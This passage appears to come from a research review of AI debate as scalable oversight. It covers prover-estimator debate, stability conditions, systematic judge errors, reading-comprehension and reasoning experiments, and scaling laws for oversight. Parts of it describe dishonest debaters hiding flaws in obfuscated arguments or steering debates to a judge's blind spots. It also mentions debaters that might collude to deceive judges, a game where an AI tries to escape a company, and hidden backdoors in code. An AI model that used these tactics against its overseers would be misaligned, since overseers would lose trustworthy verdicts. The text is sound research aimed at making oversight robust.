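A more developed remedy changes what the critic has to do. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, replace the critic with an estimator, which doesn't have to locate a flaw. It only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true. The proposer, which they call the prover, then has to find a mistake in those probabilities. The debate runs as follows:

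1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives the probability that the answer is yes.
2. The prover breaks the claim into a few subclaims and declares whether the estimator's probability for the claim was too low, too high or about right.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims. These can express how the subclaims are related, for example that exactly one of them is false but it can't tell which.
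4. A computer draws a true or false value for each subclaim from these probabilities and works out whether the original claim would then be true.
5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the debate repeats from step 2 with that subclaim and the estimator's probability for it.
6. When the debate reaches a claim simple enough for a person to judge, the person's verdict replaces the computer's draw.

At each level, the prover receives

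stake × direction × (outcome − estimator's earlier probability),

and the estimator loses the same amount. The outcome is 1 for true and 0 for false. The direction is 1 if the prover said "too low", −1 if it said "too high" and 0 if it said "about right". The prover also receives a small payment at the start if its answer matches a random draw from the estimator's first probability.

Suppose a claim is true and the estimator gives it only 40%. The prover says "too low". If the estimator then gives probabilities for the subclaims that imply 90% for the claim, it has contradicted itself, and the prover earns 0.5 of the stake on average. If its subclaim probabilities still imply 40%, it must be wrong about at least one subclaim, and the prover moves the debate to that subclaim. If the estimator still says 40% at the bottom level, the person's verdict of "true" earns the prover 0.6 of the final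 stake. The stakes grow enough from level to level that this last gain outweighs any earlier losses.

An obfuscated argument no longer benefits the prover. Suppose exactly one of 100 subclaims is false and neither side knows which. The estimator says that the main claim is false and that each subclaim is 99% likely to be true, with exactly one false. These statements are consistent, so the prover gains nothing by comparing them. If the prover picks a subclaim and says that 99% is too low, it gains 0.01 of the stake in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 of the stake in the other, for an average gain of zero.

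Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this to reviewing code. A reviewer may be unable to find the bug but can tell where bugs are likely. The reviewer can then put the burden of proof on the programmer by withholding approval until the programmer supplies enough tests.

### The stability condition

Shifting the burden in this way could let an estimator defeat an honest prover's good argument by doubting every subclaim a little. The protocol therefore works only for arguments whose conclusions change little when each subclaim is slightly doubtful. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has probability at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε, however the errors are related to each other.

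The value of ρ depends on how the conclusion combines the subclaims:

| What the conclusion needs | What is true | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| A majority of studies | Two thirds support it | 4 |
| A majority of 99 papers | 50 support it | 50 |
| All 100 subclaims | All 100 are true | 100 |

In the first row, errors in a quarter of the supporting studies are enough to remove the majority. If a randomly chosen quarter of them is wrong each time, each study is wrong with probability ¼ but the conclusion always changes, so ρ is 4. In the last row, exactly one randomly chosen subclaim could be wrong each time. Each subclaim would then be wrong only 1% of the time, but the conclusion would always be wrong.

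Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two main results. First, if the prover can correctly answer every subclaim that comes up and its argument is ρ-stable, it can earn at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average by being honest in a debate with *d* levels, even against an estimator with unlimited computing power. Second, for any strategy the prover uses, some estimator that needs only moderately more computing power can limit the prover's average earnings to 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ times the share of questions the prover answers correctly, plus a small margin. A prover that answers 80% of questions correctly can thus expect at most about 80% of the average an honest prover is guaranteed.

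The second result doesn't depend on stability. A prover with only an unstable argument for a true claim loses on average, so the protocol rejects some true claims but doesn't reward obfuscation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the protocol has to reject these claims because it can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones.

Stability also determines how much training the prover-estimator protocol needs. Suppose every claim rests on a majority of nine subclaims, six of which point to the right answer, so that ρ is 3. A debate five levels deep has 59,049 possible final claims, and a critic that chose its path at random would need about that many debates to find a single flaw. The protocol gives a useful signal after on the order of 3⁵, or 243, debates. If all nine subclaims had to be true, ρ would be 9 and the protocol would need about as many debates as the random critic.

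The main theorem behind the guarantee had an error in the original 2025 paper because of how the paper defined stability, and the corrected version dates from July 2026. The bound on the estimator's work grows exponentially with the number of subclaims at each level, and ten subclaims already contribute a factor of about a billion. More importantly, the proof shows only that a suitable estimator exists. The proof's procedure for constructing one requires knowing the true answers, so nobody can run it, and ordinary training would have to find such an estimator some other way.

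Mathematical proofs violate the stability condition most clearly. Likewise, a claim that a program has no security hole is unstable if it amounts to a claim about every line. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having debaters prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and using the prover-estimator protocol for claims that rest on evidence. The condition suits scientific and legal questions better, because their conclusions usually rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

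Even there, the pieces may be less independent than they look. If 20 of 30 supporting studies used the same faulty data, the rule for combining them has to account for that. The May 2026 post *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that existing protocols such as debate lack a good way to combine correlated evidence. This is a serious limitation for fuzzy tasks, which are tasks where no program or answer key can check the answers.

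### A first attempt at training

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models on the protocol, using multiple-choice questions about passages often several thousand words long. The prover and the estimator began as copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model, and stronger models stood in for the human judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had recommended that the estimator learn faster than the prover, and Guan and Hou updated the estimator five times as often as the prover. They also trained it directly on verdicts about the subclaims, which is more help than the protocol provides.

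Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy fluctuated around 60% without improving. The prover's average reward stayed mostly negative, and its behaviour barely changed. In a sample debate from a run with a three-billion-parameter model, the estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level even though it was given the passage, and the prover's subclaims were mostly unrelated to the claims they were meant to support. An eight-billion-parameter model did no better over 120 rounds of training, which took four days.

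Guan and Hou match these failures to the theory's assumptions. The theory assumes well-calibrated probabilities, but the estimator's errors fluctuated throughout. It assumes stable decompositions, but the subclaims drifted from the claims above them. It assumes each side plays nearly its best response, but the prover hardly responded to its rewards. It also assumes a reliable judge at the bottom, but the stronger models' verdicts were noisy, and the resulting rewards were only weakly related to correctness.

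Guan and Hou call the problem structural rather than a matter of scale, but their own list of limitations weakens that claim. The models were small, the debates were shallow, and the experiment didn't measure obfuscation. Debates in which the prover can't write a relevant subclaim don't test whether it could hide a flaw in one. Guan and Hou say that the results don't refute the protocol. The results do show that rewarding small models according to the formula isn't enough to make them play the game as intended. Their plan for a better test is to make the judge's verdicts consistent first, then train the estimator alone until its probabilities are accurate, and introduce deliberately hidden flaws only at the end.

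### Errors that a debater can predict

Locating the flaw doesn't help if the judge then gets it wrong, and errors that judges share are much more harmful than random ones. Suppose a judge gives the wrong answer to any final question 10% of the time, at random. Taking the majority answer of five such judges reduces the error rate to about 0.9%, and adding more judges reduces it further. But if all five share a misconception about floating ice, they will give the same wrong answer, and adding more judges who share it won't help. Likewise, taking several samples from the same model judge removes only the random part of its error.

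Suppose that a recursive debate could end on any of 1,000 final questions and that the judge is predictably wrong about ten of them. If the final question were chosen at random, the judge would be wrong in 1% of debates. But the debaters influence where the debate ends, so the dishonest side can try to steer it to one of those ten. A dishonest critic that can choose the path can win every time if there is one true claim that the judge will reject. A dishonest proposer needs a false claim that the judge will accept, and tries to construct its argument so that the error falls there. The honest critic can then lose even after leading the judge to the false claim.

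A smaller argument is only somewhat safer. If a random 1% of claims are blind spots, an argument with 100 final claims has a 63% chance of containing at least one. A judge who errs at random on 10% of questions can therefore be better than one who errs predictably on 1%, as long as the first judge can be asked several times.

According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) shows that systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argues on theoretical grounds that diverse juries might reduce the risk. Training can make the problem worse. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) points out that when AI systems do safety research, optimisation pressure concentrates their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

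### Modelling the judge's errors

One response is to find out where people go wrong. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias*, warn that evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors in scalable oversight, and UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has invited cognitive scientists to work on problems of this kind. *Can we trust the judge?* sets out a proposal that nobody has yet tested. Judges would rate every subclaim in a debate, and researchers would calculate each judge's sensitivity with a measure from psychology:

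d′ = z(share of true subclaims accepted) − z(share of false subclaims accepted).

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. d′ measures how well a judge tells true claims from false ones, separately from the judge's general tendency to accept claims. A judge who accepts 84% of true subclaims and 16% of false ones has a d′ of about 2, and so does a judge who accepts 98% of true subclaims and 50% of false ones. But a dishonest proposer would much prefer the second judge, who accepts more false subclaims.

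The proposal also includes a third model, trained on data from more than 130 psychology experiments, which would flag subclaims likely to exploit a human bias. Software would withhold a flagged subclaim or show it to the judge with a warning. The proposal leaves open whether a model trained on such experiments could recognise manipulation in ordinary argument. Also, d′ is an average, like accuracy, so it can be high even for a judge who is always wrong about the same ten questions in a thousand.

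Another response is to accept that some errors will remain in unknown places and design the debate to tolerate them. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions. The critic may then choose up to that fraction of all possible questions and replace the judge's answers to them. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, the proposer can win only with an argument that survives any set of judge errors within that limit.

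With 1,000 possible questions and an ε of 1%, the critic can overturn any ten answers. A conclusion that needs all 100 of its supporting answers to be favourable will then fail, while one that needs only 60 will survive if 75 are favourable, because 65 remain. The stability condition requires much the same robustness, so both problems are less serious for tasks with more evidence than the conclusion needs. Because a long chain of reasoning depends on every step, this protocol, like the prover-estimator one, would reject it even when every step is sound.

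It is hard to specify which questions the 1% covers. A judge may be wrong about 1% of the questions people ordinarily ask, but trained debaters may ask very different ones. If they steer half of their debates to questions the judge gets wrong, the judge will be wrong about half of the questions that come up. Researchers can observe which questions trained debaters steer towards, but they would still have to assume that the judge is right about nearly all of them. Irving's post also leaves open how well the rule would work for debaters with limited computing power.

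There is also no easy way to choose ε. Measuring it requires the right answers, which are missing for the questions that call for debate. A reply in the discussion of the post suggests estimating ε by giving some questions to larger teams with more expertise and time. It also suggests raising ε until the system can no longer do useful work and then lowering it a little, but acknowledges that this sets ε by what is competitive rather than by what is safe.

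## Experiments on what the judge lacks: information or reasoning ability

To test debate on questions with known answers, experimenters have to create an information gap or a reasoning gap. The early experiments created an information gap using QuALITY, a multiple-choice test on long passages. Most are science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words, so a judge can rarely work out the answer from general knowledge.

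### Early failures and later gains on hidden stories

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 writers to argue for either the right answer or a wrong answer to a question about a story. Each argument could have at most 500 characters and up to three supporting excerpts from the story. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and it was five times larger for wrong answers because those are harder to defend. The judges were 194 online workers who had 90 seconds to look through the story. Some saw only the story, some also saw both sides' excerpts, and some saw the arguments too. On about half of the questions, the wrong answer being defended had fooled hurried readers and was the one careful readers found most tempting. On these questions, the excerpts raised judges' accuracy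 from 68.0% to 73.3%, but adding the arguments did not help further, with accuracy at 71.7%.

The writers hadn't seen each other's arguments, so they couldn't rebut them. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a counter-argument to each argument and gave judges up to five minutes. Judges who saw only the story and excerpts were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5% of the time, and abstained on the rest. Judges who also saw the arguments and counter-arguments were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. The difference was not statistically significant, and the arguments still didn't help when the researchers paid judges more to abstain if unsure.

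In both experiments, the judges could consult the story, and the comparison group already had the excerpts that the two sides had chosen. The results therefore show that the arguments added little to the excerpts, but not how much a debate would help a judge who had neither the story nor the excerpts.

Michael and colleagues hid the whole story from the judge. Their 19 participants, who both debated and judged, included 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team. In each round, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 quoted from the story, so the two debaters together could quote at most about 1.8% of an average story per round. The judge could question the debaters and decided when to end the debate. Judges' scores rose with the probability they gave to the right answer and fell slightly with each extra round.

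In 91% of the debates, the judge's initial confidence was within five points of even odds. This matters because accuracy after a debate may partly reflect what the judge already knew, as Carro and colleagues point out. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, a difference that is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). The comparison was also imperfect, because Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy four months into the study and the mix of participants had changed by then. They estimated that someone who had read the story would be right about 92.5% of the time.

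When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, judges were 78% accurate with debate and 80% accurate with consultancy, so debate had no advantage. GPT-4 quoted about a third as much new text per round as the human debaters, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations. It was also less persuasive when defending a wrong answer, as judges still chose the right one 87% of the time with a GPT-4 consultant but only 60% of the time with a human consultant.

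Khan and colleagues then found a gain with language models as debaters. Their strongest debater, GPT-4 Turbo, wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second copy of the model that couldn't see the story picked the most persuasive. Debates lasted three rounds. In the human study, 21 judges made 953 judgements on 47 questions. The table compares the two teams' results.

| Debaters | Judges | No debaters | Consultancy | Debate |
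|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | not tested | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | People | not tested | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

A model judge that could read the story scored 92.5%, so debate closed about 60% of the gap between guessing and reading.

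Picking the best of 16 arguments doesn't fully explain why Khan and colleagues succeeded where Michael and colleagues had not. Human judges' accuracy in debate was between 86% and 92% in every trial Khan and colleagues ran with a GPT-4 model, including their first trial with human judges, which used the same version of GPT-4 as Michael and colleagues and didn't select among arguments. The two studies also differed in their prompts, judges and rules. For example, Michael and colleagues let judges stop after a single round, which contributed to a quarter of the wrong verdicts in their debates between humans.

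Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the models were. More persuasive debaters made the model judge more accurate, because they improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones, while more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate. This is the strongest evidence from fixed debaters that having an opponent changes which skills help a model convince the judge, but all of it comes from questions about stories hidden from the judge.

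### What verified quotations contributed

Khan and colleagues, like Michael and colleagues, had software mark genuine quotations. To measure how much this helped, Khan and colleagues ran debates with quotations only, with arguments only, and with both. The model judge did worst with arguments only, better with both, and best with quotations only. The arguments mainly helped the debater with the wrong answer. Without checked quotations, that debater could invent a different story and the judge could not detect it.

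Human judges also relied on the quotations. In a survey of 16, 81% said they mostly used quotations to decide. The most common reason human judges got a debate wrong, present in 67% of those cases, was that the honest debater had used evidence badly, usually by choosing poor quotations.

Longer debates didn't help the model judges either. Their accuracy was highest after one or two rounds, and weaker judges got worse after that. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports the same accuracy for one-turn and two-turn debates, even with trained debaters. Debaters can't rebut each other in a one-turn debate, so this result suggests that most of the benefit of debate doesn't come from rebuttals.

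These findings suggest that debate on QuALITY is mostly a way of retrieving evidence. But the amount of evidence can't matter most, because judges did better after human debates than after human consultancies, even though the debates revealed less of the story on average (3.5%, compared with 5.8%). Who chooses the evidence also matters. A consultant defending a wrong answer can leave out the passage that refutes it, and the judge doesn't know what to ask for. Michael and colleagues found this problem in 52% of the human consultancies that judges got wrong, and Khan and colleagues found it in 74% of theirs. In a debate, the opponent has read the same story and wants the judge to see the missing passage. If the opponent can't produce a passage that refutes the claim, the judge has some reason to believe it.

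So on QuALITY, the opponent probably helps mainly by searching the text for what the other side would leave out. One round is often enough for that, since each side can present its best passages straight away.

A hidden image creates a similar information gap, but a description is harder to check than a quotation. In *Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025), models that can see an image argue before a judge that can't. The paper warns that an eloquent model can mislead the judge by describing things that aren't in the image, and suggests giving the judge a partial view or tying the arguments more closely to the image.

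### Nine tasks and four judges

Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested whether debate also helps when the judge has the same information as the debaters. They used 128 questions from each of nine tasks, all reduced to a choice between two answers. In three tasks, only the debaters could see a relevant text: QuALITY, yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles, and hard science questions for which the text was an expert's explanation. In five others, the judge and the debaters had the same material: school mathematics, logic puzzles, general academic knowledge, common misconceptions, and the same hard science questions without the explanation. The ninth task used college-level questions with images that both the judge and the debaters could see.

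Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters and consultants. The four judges ranged from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro. When the researchers assigned the sides, debate beat consultancy across the tasks, although consultancy with assigned sides is a weak baseline.

The comparison with direct question answering is more informative, and it depended on both the task and the judge:

| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone, text hidden | Debate compared with answering alone, same text for all |
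|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

Where the text was hidden, every judge except the weakest gained from debate, but all of them did better when they could read the text than when they relied on a debate about it. Where nothing was hidden, only GPT-3.5 gained. Kenton and colleagues regard GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro as the most relevant judges for tasks without a hidden text, since Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the debates and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters. The results for these two judges therefore suggest a small benefit or none. On the image questions, debate and direct answering did not differ significantly.

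Khan and colleagues had already seen signs of this. With GPT-4 as both debater and judge, debate beat the best single-model method on only one of ten benchmarks, the one about common misconceptions. Debates between GPT-4 models also didn't help a weaker judge, Claude 2, on general academic questions. On very hard science questions, the debaters often lacked the knowledge to make a good case. However, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate beat consultancy on code, logic and mathematics once the judge was above a certain level of ability. The poor results with 2024 models therefore don't rule out debate for reasoning tasks.

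Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that their strongest judge had got wrong to find out why. Twelve were about logic puzzles. In 11 of those, the judge itself had made a logical error, often failing to recognise a flaw that the honest debater had correctly identified in the other side's argument. The other 12 were about common misconceptions, and in six of them the dishonest debater had exploited an ambiguity in the question.

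On a logic puzzle, then, the judge must evaluate the debaters' reasoning with the same ability that was too weak to solve the puzzle. Asking the judge to reason step by step before its verdict made no difference or lowered accuracy, possibly because weak judges then relied on their own reasoning instead of the debaters'.

### When debaters choose their side

Kenton and colleagues also estimated the results of open consultancy and open debate without running new debates. They asked Gemini 1.5 Pro for its own answer to each question, then kept only the consultancies in which it had defended that answer. In the debates, they treated the debater defending that answer as the one who had chosen its side. The model's own answer was right on 88% of the questions with a hidden text, 84% of those without one, and 71% of those with images.

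Judges in open consultancy usually agreed with the consultant, whether it was right or wrong. Judges in open debate were slightly less accurate when the model had chosen the correct answer, but much more accurate when it had chosen a wrong one. Overall, judges were more accurate with open consultancy than with open debate on the hidden-text tasks. On the other tasks, the strongest judge was about equally accurate with both, while weaker judges were more accurate with open consultancy.

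Debate can catch more errors and still lower overall accuracy if it also leads the judge to reject more right answers. If the model answers 88 of 100 questions correctly, each percentage point of accuracy that debate loses on those questions has to be offset by a gain of more than seven points on the other 12. If the model answers 71 correctly, a gain of about two and a half points on the other 29 is enough. A second debater therefore helps accuracy more when the first is often wrong.

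The choice also depends on the purpose. If a model is right 88% of the time, someone who wants the best available answer may do better to accept its recommendation. But there is reason to prefer debate for finding the 12% of answers that are wrong, or for avoiding rewarding them in training, even if debate rejects more right answers. Kenton and colleagues considered catching wrong answers more important for training, because consultancy with a weak judge risks reinforcing the model's existing mistakes.

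### Tasks that suit debate as retrieval

For fixed debaters, then, the evidence best supports using debate on questions whose answers depend on a few passages in a source that the judge can't read in full. A judge that can read the whole source should do so, because reading beat debate for all four judges in the 2024 study. Debate becomes useful when the source is too long to read, such as the complete log of an agent's actions or the correspondence in a large lawsuit. Something independent of the debaters must also confirm that each excerpt they quote is genuine.

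Debate still doesn't suit some questions about long texts. If a debater falsely says that a contract contains no exclusivity clause, the opponent can quote the clause. But there may be no single quotation that settles whether a book's narrator gradually loses faith in a friend, and each side can find passages that seem to support its answer. In 26% of the debates that Khan and colleagues' human judges got wrong, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations, and in 14% it required large inferences beyond the text.

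Anyone considering debate for such a task can test whether the arguments help judges by showing one group the full debates and another only the verified quotations from both sides. If the second group did just as well, two models could search for opposing evidence without debating, which would take less compute.

For reasoning tasks, debaters need an equivalent of the verified quotation. Khan and colleagues suggest giving them simulators for debates about mathematics and experimental data for debates about physics. For code, a program can run a test case and show the judge the result, so the judge doesn't have to work out what the code does. Where no such check exists, the critic must at least be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. *When does debate help a weak judge?* recommends checking this before using debate to reward a model on a new kind of task.

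### How wide a gap debate can bridge

The studies above mostly compare a few pairs of models. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) investigates how the chance of successful oversight changes as the overseen system becomes stronger. It uses four games between an overseer and an opponent. In the debate game, the overseer is the judge. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify the one player who is secretly eliminating them. In Backdoor Code, the overseer inspects a program in which the opponent may have hidden malicious behaviour. In Wargames, the overseer tries to stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company.

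Each model received an Elo rating, as in chess, for each role in each game. If the overseer's rating is *G* and the opponent's is *H*, the overseer wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

This is 50% when the ratings are equal and about 9% with a 400-point disadvantage. Engels and colleagues then related these ratings to general ability, measured by the models' Chatbot Arena scores. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rise in a straight line, and level off once further ability no longer helps.

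They used the fitted lines to estimate how well a chain of overseers would do. A trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so two steps with an 80% chance each give 64% overall. For a gap of 400 points in general ability and the best number of steps, the estimated chance of success was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. The estimates generally fall as the gap grows.

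Debate's lead over the other games is misleading because a judge who guesses at random is right half the time, while a random player almost never wins the other three games. Debate's 51.7% is only 1.7 percentage points better than chance, and it approaches 50% as the gap grows. These results don't mean that debate is about four times as reliable as the kind of oversight that Mafia represents.

The estimate is also an extrapolation from models that spanned only 274 points of general ability, and each debate dataset had just 20 questions. Engels and colleagues put more weight on the slopes. On hidden stories, logic puzzles and common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges, but more capable debaters were no better at misleading judges. On the Wikipedia questions, neither kind of ability made much difference. They consider this promising because it suggests a specialised judge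 could remain effective against very persuasive debaters.

Stronger debaters don't harm the judge in these results, but they don't help it either, as proponents of debate hope they will. Khan and colleagues found that stronger debaters clearly improved judge accuracy. Kenton and colleagues found a smaller improvement in 2024, mainly on tasks with a text hidden from the judge. Engels and colleagues found almost none, even on QuALITY. The three teams used different debaters and measured their strength differently, so the results aren't strictly contradictory, but the trend is too inconsistent to support a forecast for much stronger models.

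The debates in these experiments were also free-form, and the judge read the whole exchange, whereas the theorems mostly concern debates that narrow to one claim the judge can check. The experts Barnes and colleagues recruited in 2019 found free-form debate unreliable against a determined dishonest debater. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) also study free-form debate in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*. Results from free-form debate don't confirm the theorems or show that a recursive protocol would fail.

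### What fixed debaters cannot show

In nearly all of these experiments with AI debaters, researchers prompted an existing model to debate without training it further. The theoretical guarantees, however, apply to debaters that have learned to play the game well. Generating several arguments and keeping the most persuasive imitates a little of what training would do. This raised judge accuracy in Khan and colleagues' experiments, but in the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, choosing the best of four arguments made the debater more persuasive without significantly improving judge accuracy.

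Models trained to be honest also make unconvincing opponents. Khan and colleagues found that debaters assigned a wrong answer often conceded or admitted to errors they had just introduced, especially in mathematics. If the dishonest debater always gives up, the judge scores 100%, but only because the debater already knew the answer. That score wouldn't measure how well debate works when the debater doesn't know the answer or is willing to deceive. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that even skilled human debaters may have missed the best dishonest strategies, which would take much more practice or training to find than their study allowed. Engels and colleagues add that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge, which none of these experiments tested.

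Using fixed models may also make debate look worse than it is. Developers train models to answer questions directly far more often than to judge arguments, and Kenton and colleagues suspect that this favours direct answering in the comparison. Khan and colleagues made GPT-3.5 a better judge by training it on the correct verdicts from human debates, but training it to imitate the human judges' reasoning made it worse.

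## Experiments on what the critic and the judge must be able to do

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues found that debate gave weak judges little or no help when the judges could see everything the debaters saw. Elasky and colleagues returned to this setting in May 2026 with newer models to find out why debate helps some judges and not others. They concluded that it depends on whether the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and on whether the judge checks the critic's claims.

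### Five pairs of models

Elasky and colleagues used 976 competitive programming problems, where a solution is right if it passes hidden tests, and 120 logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a transformation, and the solver has to apply the same transformation to a new grid and get every cell right.

In each of five pairs of models, the stronger model was both proposer and critic, and the weaker one was the judge. The gap in ability between them varied a lot. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120B solved 68% of the programming problems by itself, and its judge, gpt-oss-20B, solved 59%. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 63% of the puzzles, and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 13%.

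The judge always saw the problem and the proposer's answer, and decided whether the answer was right. In open consultancy, it also read the proposer's speeches defending the answer. In full debate, the critic first said whether it agreed with the answer and why, and then the two debaters exchanged rebuttals. Elasky and colleagues also tested two shorter formats, one with the answer only and one with the answer and the critic's opening statement. The table gives the macro-F1 of the judge's verdicts. The last column gives the critic's own macro-F1, calculated from how often it accepted right and wrong answers.

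| Debater and judge | Task | Answer only | Open consultancy | One critique | Full debate | Critic itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
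| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Before rounding, full debate beat open consultancy by 14.0, 15.7 and 14.0 points on the first three pairs. On the other two, the differences were +1.4 and −0.2 points, and the samples were large enough that a true gain of more than about five points is unlikely.

The third of these gains depends partly on the wording of the judge's instructions. Under the original prompt, the judge had to distrust the proposer's defence and work out its own check, which led the Qwen judge to reject many correct programs. With a simpler prompt, the Qwen judge's score rose from 0.69 to 0.77 in consultancy but hardly changed in debate. That cut the gain to 7.3 points, which is the better estimate for this pair. The simpler prompt made the gpt-oss judge worse in every format.

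In June the researchers added olympiad mathematics to *When does debate help a weak judge?*, their post about the work on the LessWrong forum. Debate beat consultancy on two of the three new pairings, bringing the total to five of eight. But on these problems consultancy often did worse than showing the judge the answer alone. With the gpt-oss models, the judge scored 0.68 in consultancy and 0.75 in debate, but it also scored 0.75 with only the answer, so adding debate would not have raised the score of a judge already grading answers alone. Problems marked by their final answer are also a poor test of debate, because models often reached the correct answer through nonsensical steps, and a critic can then validly object to the reasoning even though the answer is right.

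### The critic has to beat the judge

In the three pairs that gained from debate, the critic itself scored 12 to 20 points higher than the judge did when reading only the answer. In the weaker Qwen pair, the two scored about the same, and in the gpt-oss pair, the critic scored lower than the judge. When given a critique, the judges that gained scored within about three points of their critics.

A critic built on a stronger model could have no advantage, even though models are usually better at checking an answer than at producing one. The debaters in all five pairs were better at checking. They solved between 60% and 74% of the tasks and judged between 76% and 91% of answers correctly, which might suggest that they would make useful critics for any weaker judge.

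But that compares the model with itself, and checking is also easier than solving for the judge. The gpt-oss critic classified about 80% of the proposer's programs correctly, 12 points more than the share of problems it could solve. Its judge could solve 59% of the problems but classified 83% of the programs correctly without help. On average, the critic had nothing to add, even though it was much better at programming.

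Elasky and colleagues also replaced the 35-billion-parameter Qwen judge with the 122-billion-parameter model that played the critic. The judge's score in debate stayed at 0.84, but its score in consultancy rose to 0.81, so the gain from debate fell to 3.3 points. With the simpler prompt, the gain was 1.9 points and no longer statistically significant. A better judge was therefore an alternative to a critic on these tasks. A developer who can use the stronger model as the judge, and can trust it to judge, may have little reason to add a debate.

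This pattern may help explain why earlier results were mixed. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the gap between debaters and judge is neither very small nor very large. The critic has no information that the judge lacks if the gap is too small, and the judge can't evaluate the critic's point if it is too large.

### The judge has to check

One of the programming problems asks for a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number *s*. The smallest possible sum is 2*n* − 1, but the proposer's program rejected a request only if *s* was below *n* or above the maximum. A judge that saw no critique traced the program on the examples supplied with the problem, found that it handled them correctly, and accepted it. When the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge worked through a request for three nodes with a sum of 3, saw that the sum can't be less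 than 5, and rejected the program.

In another case, a program printed 4 for an input of zero when the right output was 1. The critic correctly said the program failed on that input but misstated the printed value. The gpt-oss judge responded with a table of checks that wrongly gave the program a special rule for zero. It dismissed the objection and reported 99% confidence in its verdict.

Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus review transcripts in which the judge had reached the correct verdict, and record whether the judge had done any checking of its own, such as tracing the code or constructing a counterexample. On the three pairs that gained from debate, judges checked in 78% to 100% of cases in every format. The gpt-oss judge checked in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but only 16% to 31% with one. The weakest Qwen judge's rate fell from 61–67% to 25–53%. These two judges tended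 to summarise the critic's statement as if it were testimony.

A single model produced these rates by reading the transcripts, and no human checked them. Each figure for the code pairs is based on 51 to 89 verdicts. The drops are too large to be sampling error, but the two pairs whose judges stopped checking are also the two whose critics had no advantage. Since neither judge had a better signal to use, the experiment can't show how much harm a lack of checking would do when the critic is good.

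The successful judges also may not have checked as thoroughly as these rates suggest. In the June update, the larger Qwen pair's judge had a recall (the share of cases it identifies correctly) of 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. That drop is larger than for either of the pairs that didn't gain, even though reviewers had found this judge checking in nearly every transcript. *When does debate help a weak judge?* concludes that much of the benefit probably comes from the critic's skill, with the judge "just rubber stamping". But part of the drop may occur because the questions a critic gets wrong tend to be hard for the judge too.

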